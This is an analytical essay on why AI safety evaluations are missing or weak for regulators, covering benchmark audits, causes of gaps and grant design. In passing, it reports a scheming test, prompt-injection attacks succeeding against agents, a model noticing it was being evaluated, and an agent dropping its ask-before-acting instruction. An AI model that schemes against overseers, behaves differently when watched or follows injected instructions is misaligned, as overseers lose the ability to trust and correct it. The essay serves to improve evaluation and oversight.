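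The way the benchmarks report results is a bigger problem. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. A 2% failure rate might refer to rude remarks or to usable instructions for a nerve agent, and a regulator has to know which. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers one isolated message, so these benchmarks cannot capture manipulation over a long conversation.

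Li and colleagues surveyed safety benchmarks for agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. They found two benchmarks from 2023 and 40 in total by early 2026. Six of the 40 have autonomy and control as a main subject, and nine concern risks from several agents interacting. None is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves equally safely when somebody rewords an instruction.

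Li and colleagues caution that such counts overstate the depth of coverage. All six benchmarks on autonomy and control run in sandboxes, isolated environments that may differ greatly from real use, and only one had passed peer review. Five of the six don't measure whether the agent is also useful, so an agent that did nothing could look safe. Small changes in design can also change the result substantially. In one test of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

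Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between the rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, which involve different skills, such as refusing a criminal's request or resisting a hidden attack.

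A more worrying result is that the two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, disagree sharply. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for none of the 50 attacks from InjecAgent, but nearly all of about 250 attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against them. Li and colleagues interpret the AgentDojo scores as real vulnerability, but so wide a gap could also come from how they ran or scored one of the tests. A regulator who saw only the InjecAgent result could reach the opposite conclusion about these models from one who saw only the AgentDojo result.

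In a newer mapping, from September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, choosing those they thought gave the clearest evidence. They ran 1,188 items from these benchmarks on 18 models. All four risks have some tests this time, but coverage is still uneven. To check how stable the results were, the researchers reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, its safety score fell by 14 to 37 points compared with the average.

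Manipulation was again the weakest area. A human checker judged that only 67% of the altered manipulation items still tested the same harm, against 96% for loss of control, although the sample had just 24 items per risk. One of the original items asks the model to create an AI that produces propaganda against feminist movements. Refusing counts as safe, so the item tests whether a model is willing to help a propagandist, not how persuasive the propaganda would be. Measuring persuasiveness would be closer to what the Code's capability-based risk tiers require.

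### Tests that public audits cannot see

Companies and governments also have private tests, and they are most likely to keep tests secret where the hazard is greatest. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta sorts its chemical and biological evaluations into three groups: public tests, private tests of knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests of work that leads directly to harmful biological agents or close stand-ins for them. An audit of the public literature would find only the first group. Publishing the third group could help an attacker, so its absence from the literature isn't evidence that researchers have neglected it.

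Hidden tests may not be good either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside evaluators limited model access, information and time. This makes a test more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

Tests can have similar weaknesses even when a company describes them openly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the risk of loss of control as "Limited" and describes the model's cyber abilities as "competent but clearly bounded". The cyber assessment is based on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit security flaws without help. The developers acknowledge that they did not tune the software around the model for cybersecurity. A determined attacker probably would, so the result may understate what the model can do.

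Company policies give some indirect evidence of what companies do in private. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the same area in which Yu and colleagues found the fewest public benchmarks. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may differ from its written policy, so some companies may look for these risks without having committed to it.

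Outsiders may not learn that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure for reviews that outside evaluators conduct inside a company: nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, or a detailed report. At the first two levels, a public audit has no results to label. The US government's testing of models before release is similarly opaque.

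A regulator can do this check better than an outside researcher because it can demand documents. The AI Office could ask each provider to list its private tests, with the quantity each one measures, the sample size and the known error. Providers could supply this without revealing any test questions. The office could then add a column to its audit for needs that only private tests meet.

### Whether safety evaluations are underbuilt

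*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes evaluations of model capabilities as "almost ubiquitous" but current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". In late 2026, the problem is therefore no longer simply that researchers build too few safety evaluations.

A measurement can be missing even when tests for it exist, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. More tests of the same kind would not have provided that evidence.

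For most of the risks that regulators have named, then, the main problem is the validity of existing measurements, though some areas also have too few. When Li and colleagues made their survey, no benchmark focused mainly on the robustness of agents. There was also none for a failure that needs no attacker, in which an agent that runs out of memory condenses its earlier instructions and drops the one that told it to ask before acting. For covert manipulation, the evidence closest to what a regulator needs comes from a handful of trials with people, which none of these benchmark surveys would count.

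A funder has good reason to pay for a new test when a row is empty, but if the row already has several weak tests, the funder should usually pay to improve and check those first, for example by running them in realistic conditions or measuring their error. A regulator would probably learn less from a seventh sandbox benchmark on autonomy and control than from finding out whether the first six predict how agents behave in real use.

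## Why researchers build convenient benchmarks first

When a regulator needs a measurement that is missing or weak, the reason for the gap determines whether money will help. A grant can pay the participants in a persuasion trial, but it can't give a researcher access to an unreleased model or settle what counts as manipulation. Several causes are reasonably well supported, though much of the evidence comes from outside AI. They overlap, so a funder should expect more than one behind the same gap.

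### Academic credit

Scientists tend to stay with familiar topics. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured this in biomedical chemistry using about 6.5 million abstracts. They treated two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article, then checked whether earlier articles had already linked them. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones. Another 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares barely changed, although the number of untried links for each known one rose from 22 to 188. Failed projects produce no article, so scientists may attempt new links more often than these shares indicate.

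Novel work gets more citations when it succeeds. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, against 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. A scientist who cared only about citations should therefore try a new link only if the project is at least 8.38/11.00 = 76% as likely to succeed as a safe one. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues doubt that novel projects succeed often enough to justify the risk, but this is a judgement, because they couldn't observe the failures.

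An AI researcher can write another question set in a familiar format, which will probably lead to a publication, or run a large trial that may end without a clear result. A researcher who moves to an unfamiliar topic also gives up some hard-won expertise.

Even researchers who build a new dataset may find that nobody uses it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) analysed 43,140 uses of machine-learning datasets and traced more than half to datasets from twelve institutions. In the median research area, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that area's task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on data designed for image generation. Borrowing was less common in language research, where the median rate was 27.4%. The data stop in mid-2021, before chatbots became popular,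 so the exact shares have probably changed.

Some concentration is healthy, because researchers need a common test to compare their models. But concentration also means that a funder has to plan for a test's use as well as its creation. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a separate track to reward work on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that rewards alone will diversify the datasets people use. They also want substantial funding for people at poorer institutions.

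A funder should suspect a credit problem if nobody has done the work even though the method is known, the cost is modest and the data are open. Another sign is a good test that hardly anyone uses. The funder could also ask a few qualified researchers what the project would do for a doctoral student's career. Evans, quoted in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, suggests rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding researchers instead of projects so that each researcher can spread the risk across their own work.

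### Available data

Reusing existing questions makes a benchmark much easier to write. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling (taking items from readily accessible datasets), and another 27.0% relied on it in part. A later passage in the paper gives 27.0% as the total, so the share using any convenience sampling is either 27% or 39%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

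Borrowed questions were written for other purposes, which affect what they test. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark built from AIME is therefore a poor test of how a model handles awkward numbers. Public questions may also be in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 on a coding-contest website, but solved none of the later ones.

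Available data can also discourage people from looking elsewhere. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when everyone is rational and the data are accurate.

In one of their numerical examples, five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, for an average of 3.6. Any number of people can share a project without reducing its value. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth.

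If nobody knows anything at the start, the five try different projects and earn 3.6 each on average. In the second round, they all move to the best one. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 15, so the best is worth about 11.0 on average, and each person earns about 14.6 over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Exploring instead earns an average of 3.6 in the first round. In the second, the explorer has a 20% chance of earning 15 and otherwise takes the 6, for an average of 7.8. The total is 11.4, so each person sensibly takes the 6 from the start. Nobody finds the project worth 15, and everyone earns 12 instead of 14.6.

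The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, who played in groups of five and searched for gems hidden in five mountains. When the researchers revealed a medium-value gem at the start, group earnings fell by about 5% and the chance of finding the most valuable gem fell by 56%. Revealing a low-value gem had no significant effect. The harm shrank when at most three players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could.

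Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in genetics. Diseases that had a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a major breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak leads. For Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, a 1982 study pointed to one gene and attracted follow-up work. Scientists didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999.

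Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI benchmarks, and the analogy is loose. Still, it suggests that a passable benchmark can be worse for a field than none. If researchers can report a score on a set of exam questions about manipulation, each has less reason to be the first to run a trial with people. A funder can look for this problem by checking where the items in existing tests come from. If several tests on a subject share a source or a format, another grant for "a manipulation benchmark" will probably produce another similar test, unless the funder rules out the usual data.

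### Cost, access and danger

Even critics of benchmarks have to consider which ones are practical to study. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests that share a name agree. They left out benchmarks that needed human scoring, more than one turn of conversation or data that weren't public. The work took about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which would cost roughly $3,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. By comparison, the trial to detect a 1-point shift in opinion would cost about £196,000 for each model.

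A larger budget solves the problem of cost but not of access. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a study that Eriksson and colleagues cite. Outsiders usually have "black-box" access to these models, so they can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside, which limits how rigorous an audit can be. They also can't easily compare models using the companies' own results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety-testing protocol that developers applied consistently across leading models. Companies differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow and how they score answers.

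Dangerous content makes it harder for researchers to get credit for their work. Someone who writes detailed questions about making a pathogen can't safely publish them, and so may not get the paper that would normally justify the effort. The work may also require a secure laboratory or staff with security clearance, which few university departments can provide.

Any of these obstacles can leave the same empty row in a coverage audit, but other evidence differs between them. If cost is the problem, there will probably be small pilot studies with too few participants for conclusive results. If access is the problem, outsiders will have published a protocol but tried it only on models anyone can download, while companies run similar tests in private. If the content is dangerous, qualified people often exist but publish very little, so the funder has to ask them directly.

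### Contested concepts and missing feedback

Some tests are hard to build because people disagree about what they should measure. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment tests often had this problem, since they try to measure qualities such as "harmlessness".

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how they deal with such disagreement. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who surveyed benchmarks for agents.) The researchers found the developers through their own contacts and social media. With only five interviews, the study can show how a problem arises but not how common it is.

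One developer of a mental-health benchmark found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful, so he organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Another developer wanted tests to represent the full range of opinion instead of aiming for agreement, because stereotypes, for instance, differ between parts of the world.

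A regulator can settle that argument for its own purposes, since it has to decide what it will treat as harm anyway. Adding more labellers won't settle it. If the regulator leaves the decision to developers, they may avoid the difficult cases. Li and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues' review, which found that 94% of the safety benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about their labels and that many handled it by excluding borderline items. Those may be the items on which a regulator most needs evidence.

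When developers each choose their own definition, tests with the same name can give quite different results. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often barely correlated with rankings on other benchmarks under the same label, and some correlations were negative. The scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, predicted agreement between two tests better than the concept they shared. A regulator therefore can't treat all "bias benchmarks" as interchangeable, though weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts.

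The interviews also suggest why developers rarely improve a test after publishing it. One developer put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company had adopted it. He had planned to maintain it but gave up. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He gave each dataset an expected expiry date because he assumed AI companies would soon train on anything public. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on user logs, feedback and red-teaming (adversarial testing) for their own safety evaluations instead of published benchmarks.

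Li and colleagues propose that bodies such as NIST collect information on how companies use benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers. Regulators could do the same, and they contribute to the lack of feedback if they never say which tests they read. A funder can check for missing feedback by asking a test's developer to name one organisation that has used the test to make a decision. To check whether a concept is contested, the funder can look for papers that define the same word in incompatible ways.

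### Commercial interest and safety scores that track capability

Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks that could make money. A safety benchmark can also help sell a product, especially if each new model scores better than the last without any work on safety. One of the five developers interviewed suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks largely as public relations.

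In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for benchmarks that could be used in this way. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests into a single number for each model, weighting the tests to spread the models out as much as possible. They then compared the models' ranking on that number with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to look less safe.

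| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with enough context to answer | Choosing the answer that the text supports | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about groups in the US | 28.5% |
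| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Declining to guess from a stereotype | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first three rows are hard to distinguish from ordinary capability tests. The rest of the table doesn't support the broader claim, which people have sometimes made since, that safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues say only that "many" do, and they add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

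A benchmark isn't always bad because its scores correlate highly with general capability. Scores on a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack should rise with general capability, and the EU Code's risk tiers depend on such measurements. A high correlation is a problem when the test is meant to measure how a model tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. BBQ included questions with enough context to answer them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported those results as a safety metric.

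Two years later, Desai and colleagues found much the same problem with newer models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks in the same category. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

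Among the exceptions, tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (where a model turns down harmless requests) ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers intended. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

A funder should be wary of a safety test that companies report eagerly and that every new generation of models passes more easily. Checking such a test takes fairly little work because Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores of the models they tested. The developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see whether the ranking resembles the one from a reasoning test. A funder could make this check a condition of the final payment.

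### Is this "undone science"?

Sociologists of science, including David Hess and Scott Frickel, use the term "undone science" for research that some groups want but institutions systematically leave undone. These groups are often communities or campaigners with little say over research budgets. The term draws attention to who decides what gets studied and who might prefer not to know.

In medicine, for example, a 2023 study described by Eriksson and colleagues compared what clinicians said they needed from AI with the existing benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and none existed for the tasks clinicians requested most urgently.

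The term fits some of the gaps that concern regulators. Measuring covert manipulation in a real product, for example, requires the company's cooperation, and the result could embarrass the company. The term fits the field as a whole less well. Those asking for better safety evaluations include the European Commission and the British government, which are powerful and can fund the work themselves. Many of the tests also exist already but are poor, and a benchmark for self-replication appeared in 2025 without a regulator having to require it. A funder can still use the idea by asking who would lose if the measurement existed. If it is the company that controls the model, a voluntary programme will probably fail.

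### AI tools make some tests cheaper

AI models can now write a benchmark's questions and scoring code, and run the test. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all from 2024 or earlier, 31.2% already used a language model to generate questions. This automation reduces the cost of question sets much more than the cost of recruiting 10,000 people, so it may widen the gap between convenient tests and the ones that regulators lack.

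Generated questions also need checking. Bean and colleagues warn that such questions may not represent the task a test is meant to cover, and advise developers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. On a specialised subject, this checking takes experts' time, which offsets part of the saving from generating the questions.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

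| Cause | Remedy | What money alone would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Little academic credit | Fund the topic by name, support people for long enough to take a risk, and line up a user for the finished test | A good deal, if the test gets used |
| Convenient data | Pay for new data and refuse proposals that recycle the usual sources | Probably another test from the same data |
| High cost | Provide a larger budget, or share one trial between several regulators | Most of what is needed |
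| Restricted access | Use legal powers to obtain access, or negotiate it before funding the work | Very little |
| Dangerous content | Provide secure facilities and cleared staff, with careers that don't depend on publishing | Some progress, if the money goes to an institution that can keep secrets |
| Contested concept | Have the regulator adopt a working definition before anyone starts building | More tests that disagree with one another |
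| No feedback from users | Tell developers who uses their test and what is wrong with it, and pay for updates | A test that soon goes out of date |
| Commercial interest | Let someone other than the company choose the test, and check whether its scores merely follow capability | Possibly a test that flatters every new model |

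## Targeted grants and the cost of changing what researchers study

A funder that wants a missing evaluation can set money aside for the topic and invite proposals. The result depends largely on who applies. Some researchers already do similar work and need little persuading, while others would have to leave a subject they have spent years learning. Economists have estimated what it costs to attract the second group, and their best evidence comes from American medical research.

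### How the NIH requests research on a topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research in two main ways. In its open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything that fits the agency's broad mission. In a request for applications, the NIH describes the research it wants, reserves money for it and sets up a separate panel to judge the proposals.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how willing scientists are to change topics for money. NIH staff told him that some requests start in Congress, which regularly asks for research on particular diseases. Others fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the NIH has no active grants. Gap-filling requests resemble those a regulator would issue after a coverage audit. They tend to concern subjects that scientists had avoided, so the estimates may overstate the cost of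 an ordinary change of topic.

### What a change of topic costs

If scientists could switch topics without difficulty, they would enter any grant competition that offered better prospects than the others, until the added applicants removed its advantage. When a competition keeps its advantage, something must be holding scientists back, and the size of the advantage roughly indicates how hard it is for them to switch.

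To measure how far a request was from a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related papers. It scores the similarity of two documents, here a request and one of the scientist's abstracts, as

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. The weight is higher if the document mentions the topic often, and lower if the topic is common in the literature. It falls with the square root of how common the topic is. So if Zika is 100 times rarer than "virus", a shared mention of Zika adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal.

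Myers then modelled the decision to apply, using about 20 million pairs of one scientist and one request. On average, a scientist had about one chance in 1,800 of applying to a given request. The model has the form

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals + other factors

Nobody can observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so Myers estimated it in four steps:

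1. Estimate each scientist's chance of applying from similarity, money and the request's other features, leaving rivals out.
2. Use the result to predict a probability for every scientist.
3. For each scientist, add up everyone else's probabilities to get the expected number of rivals.
4. Estimate the model again with that number included.

Correcting for rivals matters because a large amount of funding attracts more of them, which deters some applicants and makes the effect of money look smaller than it is. In one version of the model, leaving out rivals cut the estimated effect of money by about 40%. Even with the correction, similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. A request one standard deviation closer to that work raised the chance of an application by 0.175 percentage points, compared with 0.041 points for one standard deviation more money.

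Most of the effect comes from people who are already very close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers counted about 140,000 potential applicants, so the top percentile for a typical request would be about 1,400 people.

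The ratio φ/σ shows how much similarity a scientist will give up, when changing topics, for a little more money. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides by Myers (2024), puts this elasticity at about 0.1. A scientist will therefore accept a topic about 1% less similar for a 10% increase in expected funding, which is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it.

People often quote more dramatic numbers from an earlier draft. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, one standard deviation of change requires a fourfold rise in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives neither figure, only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The published online appendix still includes the fourfold estimate, but not the $1 million figure.

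The appendix illustrates one standard deviation with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, both also in rhesus monkeys. The scientist would need about four times the expected funding to be as happy with the immunodeficiency project as with the dengue trial, even though the two look similar to an outsider.

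The elasticity and the fourfold figure are compatible if one standard deviation is about a 30% loss of similarity, as ACSH, a US advocacy group, said in its summary of the draft. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% change takes 300% more money, or four times the original amount. This calculation assumes that each further step costs the same, which is doubtful for a large change.

In practice, NIH awards made under requests were about 8% larger than open awards in the same field and year, far short of four times as large. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, the difference was 12% for the whole grant and 22% for the first year. The differences were probably this small because the requests mostly attracted scientists who already worked on similar topics.

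### Whether better applicants make up for the cost

Myers concludes that more productive applicants may outweigh the extra cost of targeted grants. An earlier draft called the costs and benefits "quite similar".

However, the offset comes from the number of papers. Myers compared the effects of winning each kind of grant, using each application's distance from the funding cutoff to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. In the comparison with the most controls, winning either kind raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. The targeted grants therefore seem to have produced more papers in journals of about the same standing. A regulator can't count on the same benefit, because it needs one valid measurement rather than several extra papers.

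The evidence on whether researchers stay with their new topic has also changed. Based on the draft, ACSH reported that many returned to their old interests when the money ran out, but Myers's 2024 slides describe the changes of direction as persistent. This matters to an evaluation funder because someone has to keep a test up to date after the first version.

Two features of the study limit how far its numbers apply to AI. Medical researchers often need new equipment to change topic, and a single item can cost more than $100,000. AI researchers mostly need new skills and collaborators, so changing topic may cost them less. The model also assumes that every scientist knows about every request. If some distant scientists didn't apply because they never saw the announcement, rather than because they were reluctant to change topic, advertising would have been a cheaper way to attract them than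 larger awards.

### A nearby group or a distant one

Suppose a funder wants the trial of covert manipulation from the draft specification, and a political-science group that already runs persuasion experiments would do it for £150,000, including £49,000 in payments to participants. A well-known computer-science group that writes benchmarks is one standard deviation further from the topic. If the NIH's fourfold estimate held, the funder would have to offer that group £600,000.

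| | Nearby group | Distant group |
|---|---|---|
| Grant needed to attract it | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Assumed chance of a usable trial | 70% | 80% |
| Cost per usable trial | £214,000 | £750,000 |

The distant group is slightly more likely to succeed, but not nearly enough to justify the price. At these odds, it would be the better choice only if it accepted less than about £171,000. So the conclusion holds even if switching is much cheaper in AI than in medicine.

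If the nearby group lacks a particular skill, such as getting a model to argue covertly for eight weeks without breaking its instructions, the funder could pay for an engineer from the other group to join the project. Even with £50,000 for the engineer, the whole trial would cost a third of what it would take to move the computer scientists.

When no nearby group exists, the funder can invite fewer groups to compete. This makes the offer more attractive without raising the budget, because researchers respond to expected funding. If twelve groups compete on equal terms for one £150,000 grant, each can expect £12,500 on average. If the funder invites only three, each can expect £50,000. But the funder then has fewer ideas to choose from, and a public body may not be allowed to restrict the competition in this way.

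Before choosing the size of the grant, a funder should find out how many researchers already work close to the topic. It could compare the text of its call with researchers' recent abstracts, as Myers did, and ask the 20 or 30 researchers whose work is closest whether they would apply. If most say no, the obstacle may be access to models or the lack of academic credit, and a larger grant may not remove it.

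### How tightly to specify the topic

A regulator can use a detailed specification to show researchers what it needs, but the specification can also exclude better ideas. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from the US Air Force, which awards research contracts to small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The Air Force used to describe the products it wanted in great detail, such as an affordable, durable, electrically conductive replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, where firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

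*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals and funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like firms just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

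| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

The first row matters most to a regulator because it shows whether the customer went on to use the technology. The Air Force had specified exactly what it wanted in the conventional topics, but winning one of those awards made a firm no more likely to sell its product to the military. The last row suggests that some firms specialized in winning this kind of award.

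Open topics attracted younger firms, which could explain the better results. In several tests of this, Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional topics, and that conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was less specific. Both results suggest that giving firms more freedom to choose what to work on helped.

The success of the open competitions is weak evidence that a regulator should simply ask for good ideas about AI evaluation. The competitions worked partly because firms could adapt products they were already developing for private customers, and the effect was relatively larger for firms outside the defence sector. Few private customers want to know how well a chatbot can secretly manipulate people. Researchers who can choose any topic already have reasons to write another question set, and an open call would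 probably bring in many proposals to do so.

The Air Force's silver-paint topic specified a solution as well as a problem. A regulator can specify the decision, the quantity to measure and the acceptable error, and leave the method to the applicants. In the manipulation example, an applicant who proposes to ask for everyone's opinion at the start needs only 3,500 people per arm. A call for proposals that fixed the sample size at 9,800 per arm would rule out that applicant, whereas one that fixed the smallest effect the trial must detect would let them save the funder about £125,000.

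The NIH seems to avoid very narrow topics too. When Congress asked for research on Zika during the 2016–17 outbreak, the NIH request that included a Zika vaccine also covered many other dangerous viruses and bacteria. A broader topic increases the number of researchers whose work is already close to at least part of it.

A funder could also divide its money between open and conventional topics. The Air Force aimed to spend 80% of this budget on open topics and 20% on conventional ones. It would make sense for a regulator with a list of legal duties to reverse those shares and use the smaller one to look for risks not on its list. Yu and colleagues found that existing benchmarks are weak on such risks.

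### Longer or larger grants

Many funders believe that longer grants encourage researchers to take risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, gave that reason when it extended its grants from five years to seven. Myers and Tham tested the idea in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) by surveying professors at major US research institutions. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work.

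Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. They also made researchers in general less concerned with speed. Larger grants encouraged people to expand what they were already doing, while smaller ones were more likely to prompt them to start something new. But a realistic change in a grant's size or length, around 15–30%, shifted the chance that a researcher would choose any given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

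Neither the size nor the length of a grant affected whether researchers would spend more effort on accuracy or reliability. This matters to evaluation funders, who are often paying for that effort. A funder that wants a second laboratory to repeat the trial should put the repeat in the contract and pay for it separately.

Myers and Tham also estimated how researchers trade money against time. They assumed that the value of a grant of amount A lasting D years is

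value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.8. Under this formula, a researcher would give up about A/(4D) for one more year. For a grant of $1 million over five years, that is $50,000, which matches the average they report. For the median real grant at these institutions, $300,000 over three years, it is only $25,000.

So a funder will usually please applicants by making a grant larger but shorter, and will gain little by spreading the same money over more years. Since the answers concern hypothetical grants, actual behaviour could differ. But a field experiment would be extremely expensive, and real grants vary too little in design for researchers to learn much by comparing them. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant probably affects who applies more than what the winners then do. This fits the NIH evidence and weakens the case for relying on longer grants to move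 people into unfamiliar work.

### Making the new topic cheaper to enter

A funder can try to make it easier for researchers to switch topics, instead of paying them to switch. Microsoft did this by accident with the Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console. After hackers got it to work with other equipment, researchers had a cheap tool to automate motion-sensing tasks that had required specialised work.

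Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied how the Kinect's arrival affected research in computer science and electrical engineering. Nobody had planned the Kinect as a research tool, so its arrival is a natural experiment. They used software that sorts papers by topic to track what researchers wrote about, and found that the Kinect changed the direction of their work without any funder offering them money to switch.

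AI evaluation already has tools of this kind. AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, along with related tools for testing agents and cyber skills. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use them. Beaumont directs AISI and so has an interest in the tools' success, but free software does save a newcomer weeks of engineering.

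However, a tool makes research easier only on the topics it suits, and Inspect is of little help in trials with people. For covert manipulation, the equivalent of the Kinect might be a shared panel of several thousand volunteers who have agreed to take part in long trials, with ethical approval and a chat interface already in place. A psychologist could then run a study without building any of this. The panel would be expensive to set up, but several regulators could share it, and each further study would cost much less than the first.

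### Grants for AI evaluation

Public AI grants have mostly named broad areas of safety and let applicants decide whether to measure anything. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, has £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The £5 million would cover 25 grants of the maximum size. Despite its name, the fund awards grants rather than running a contest.

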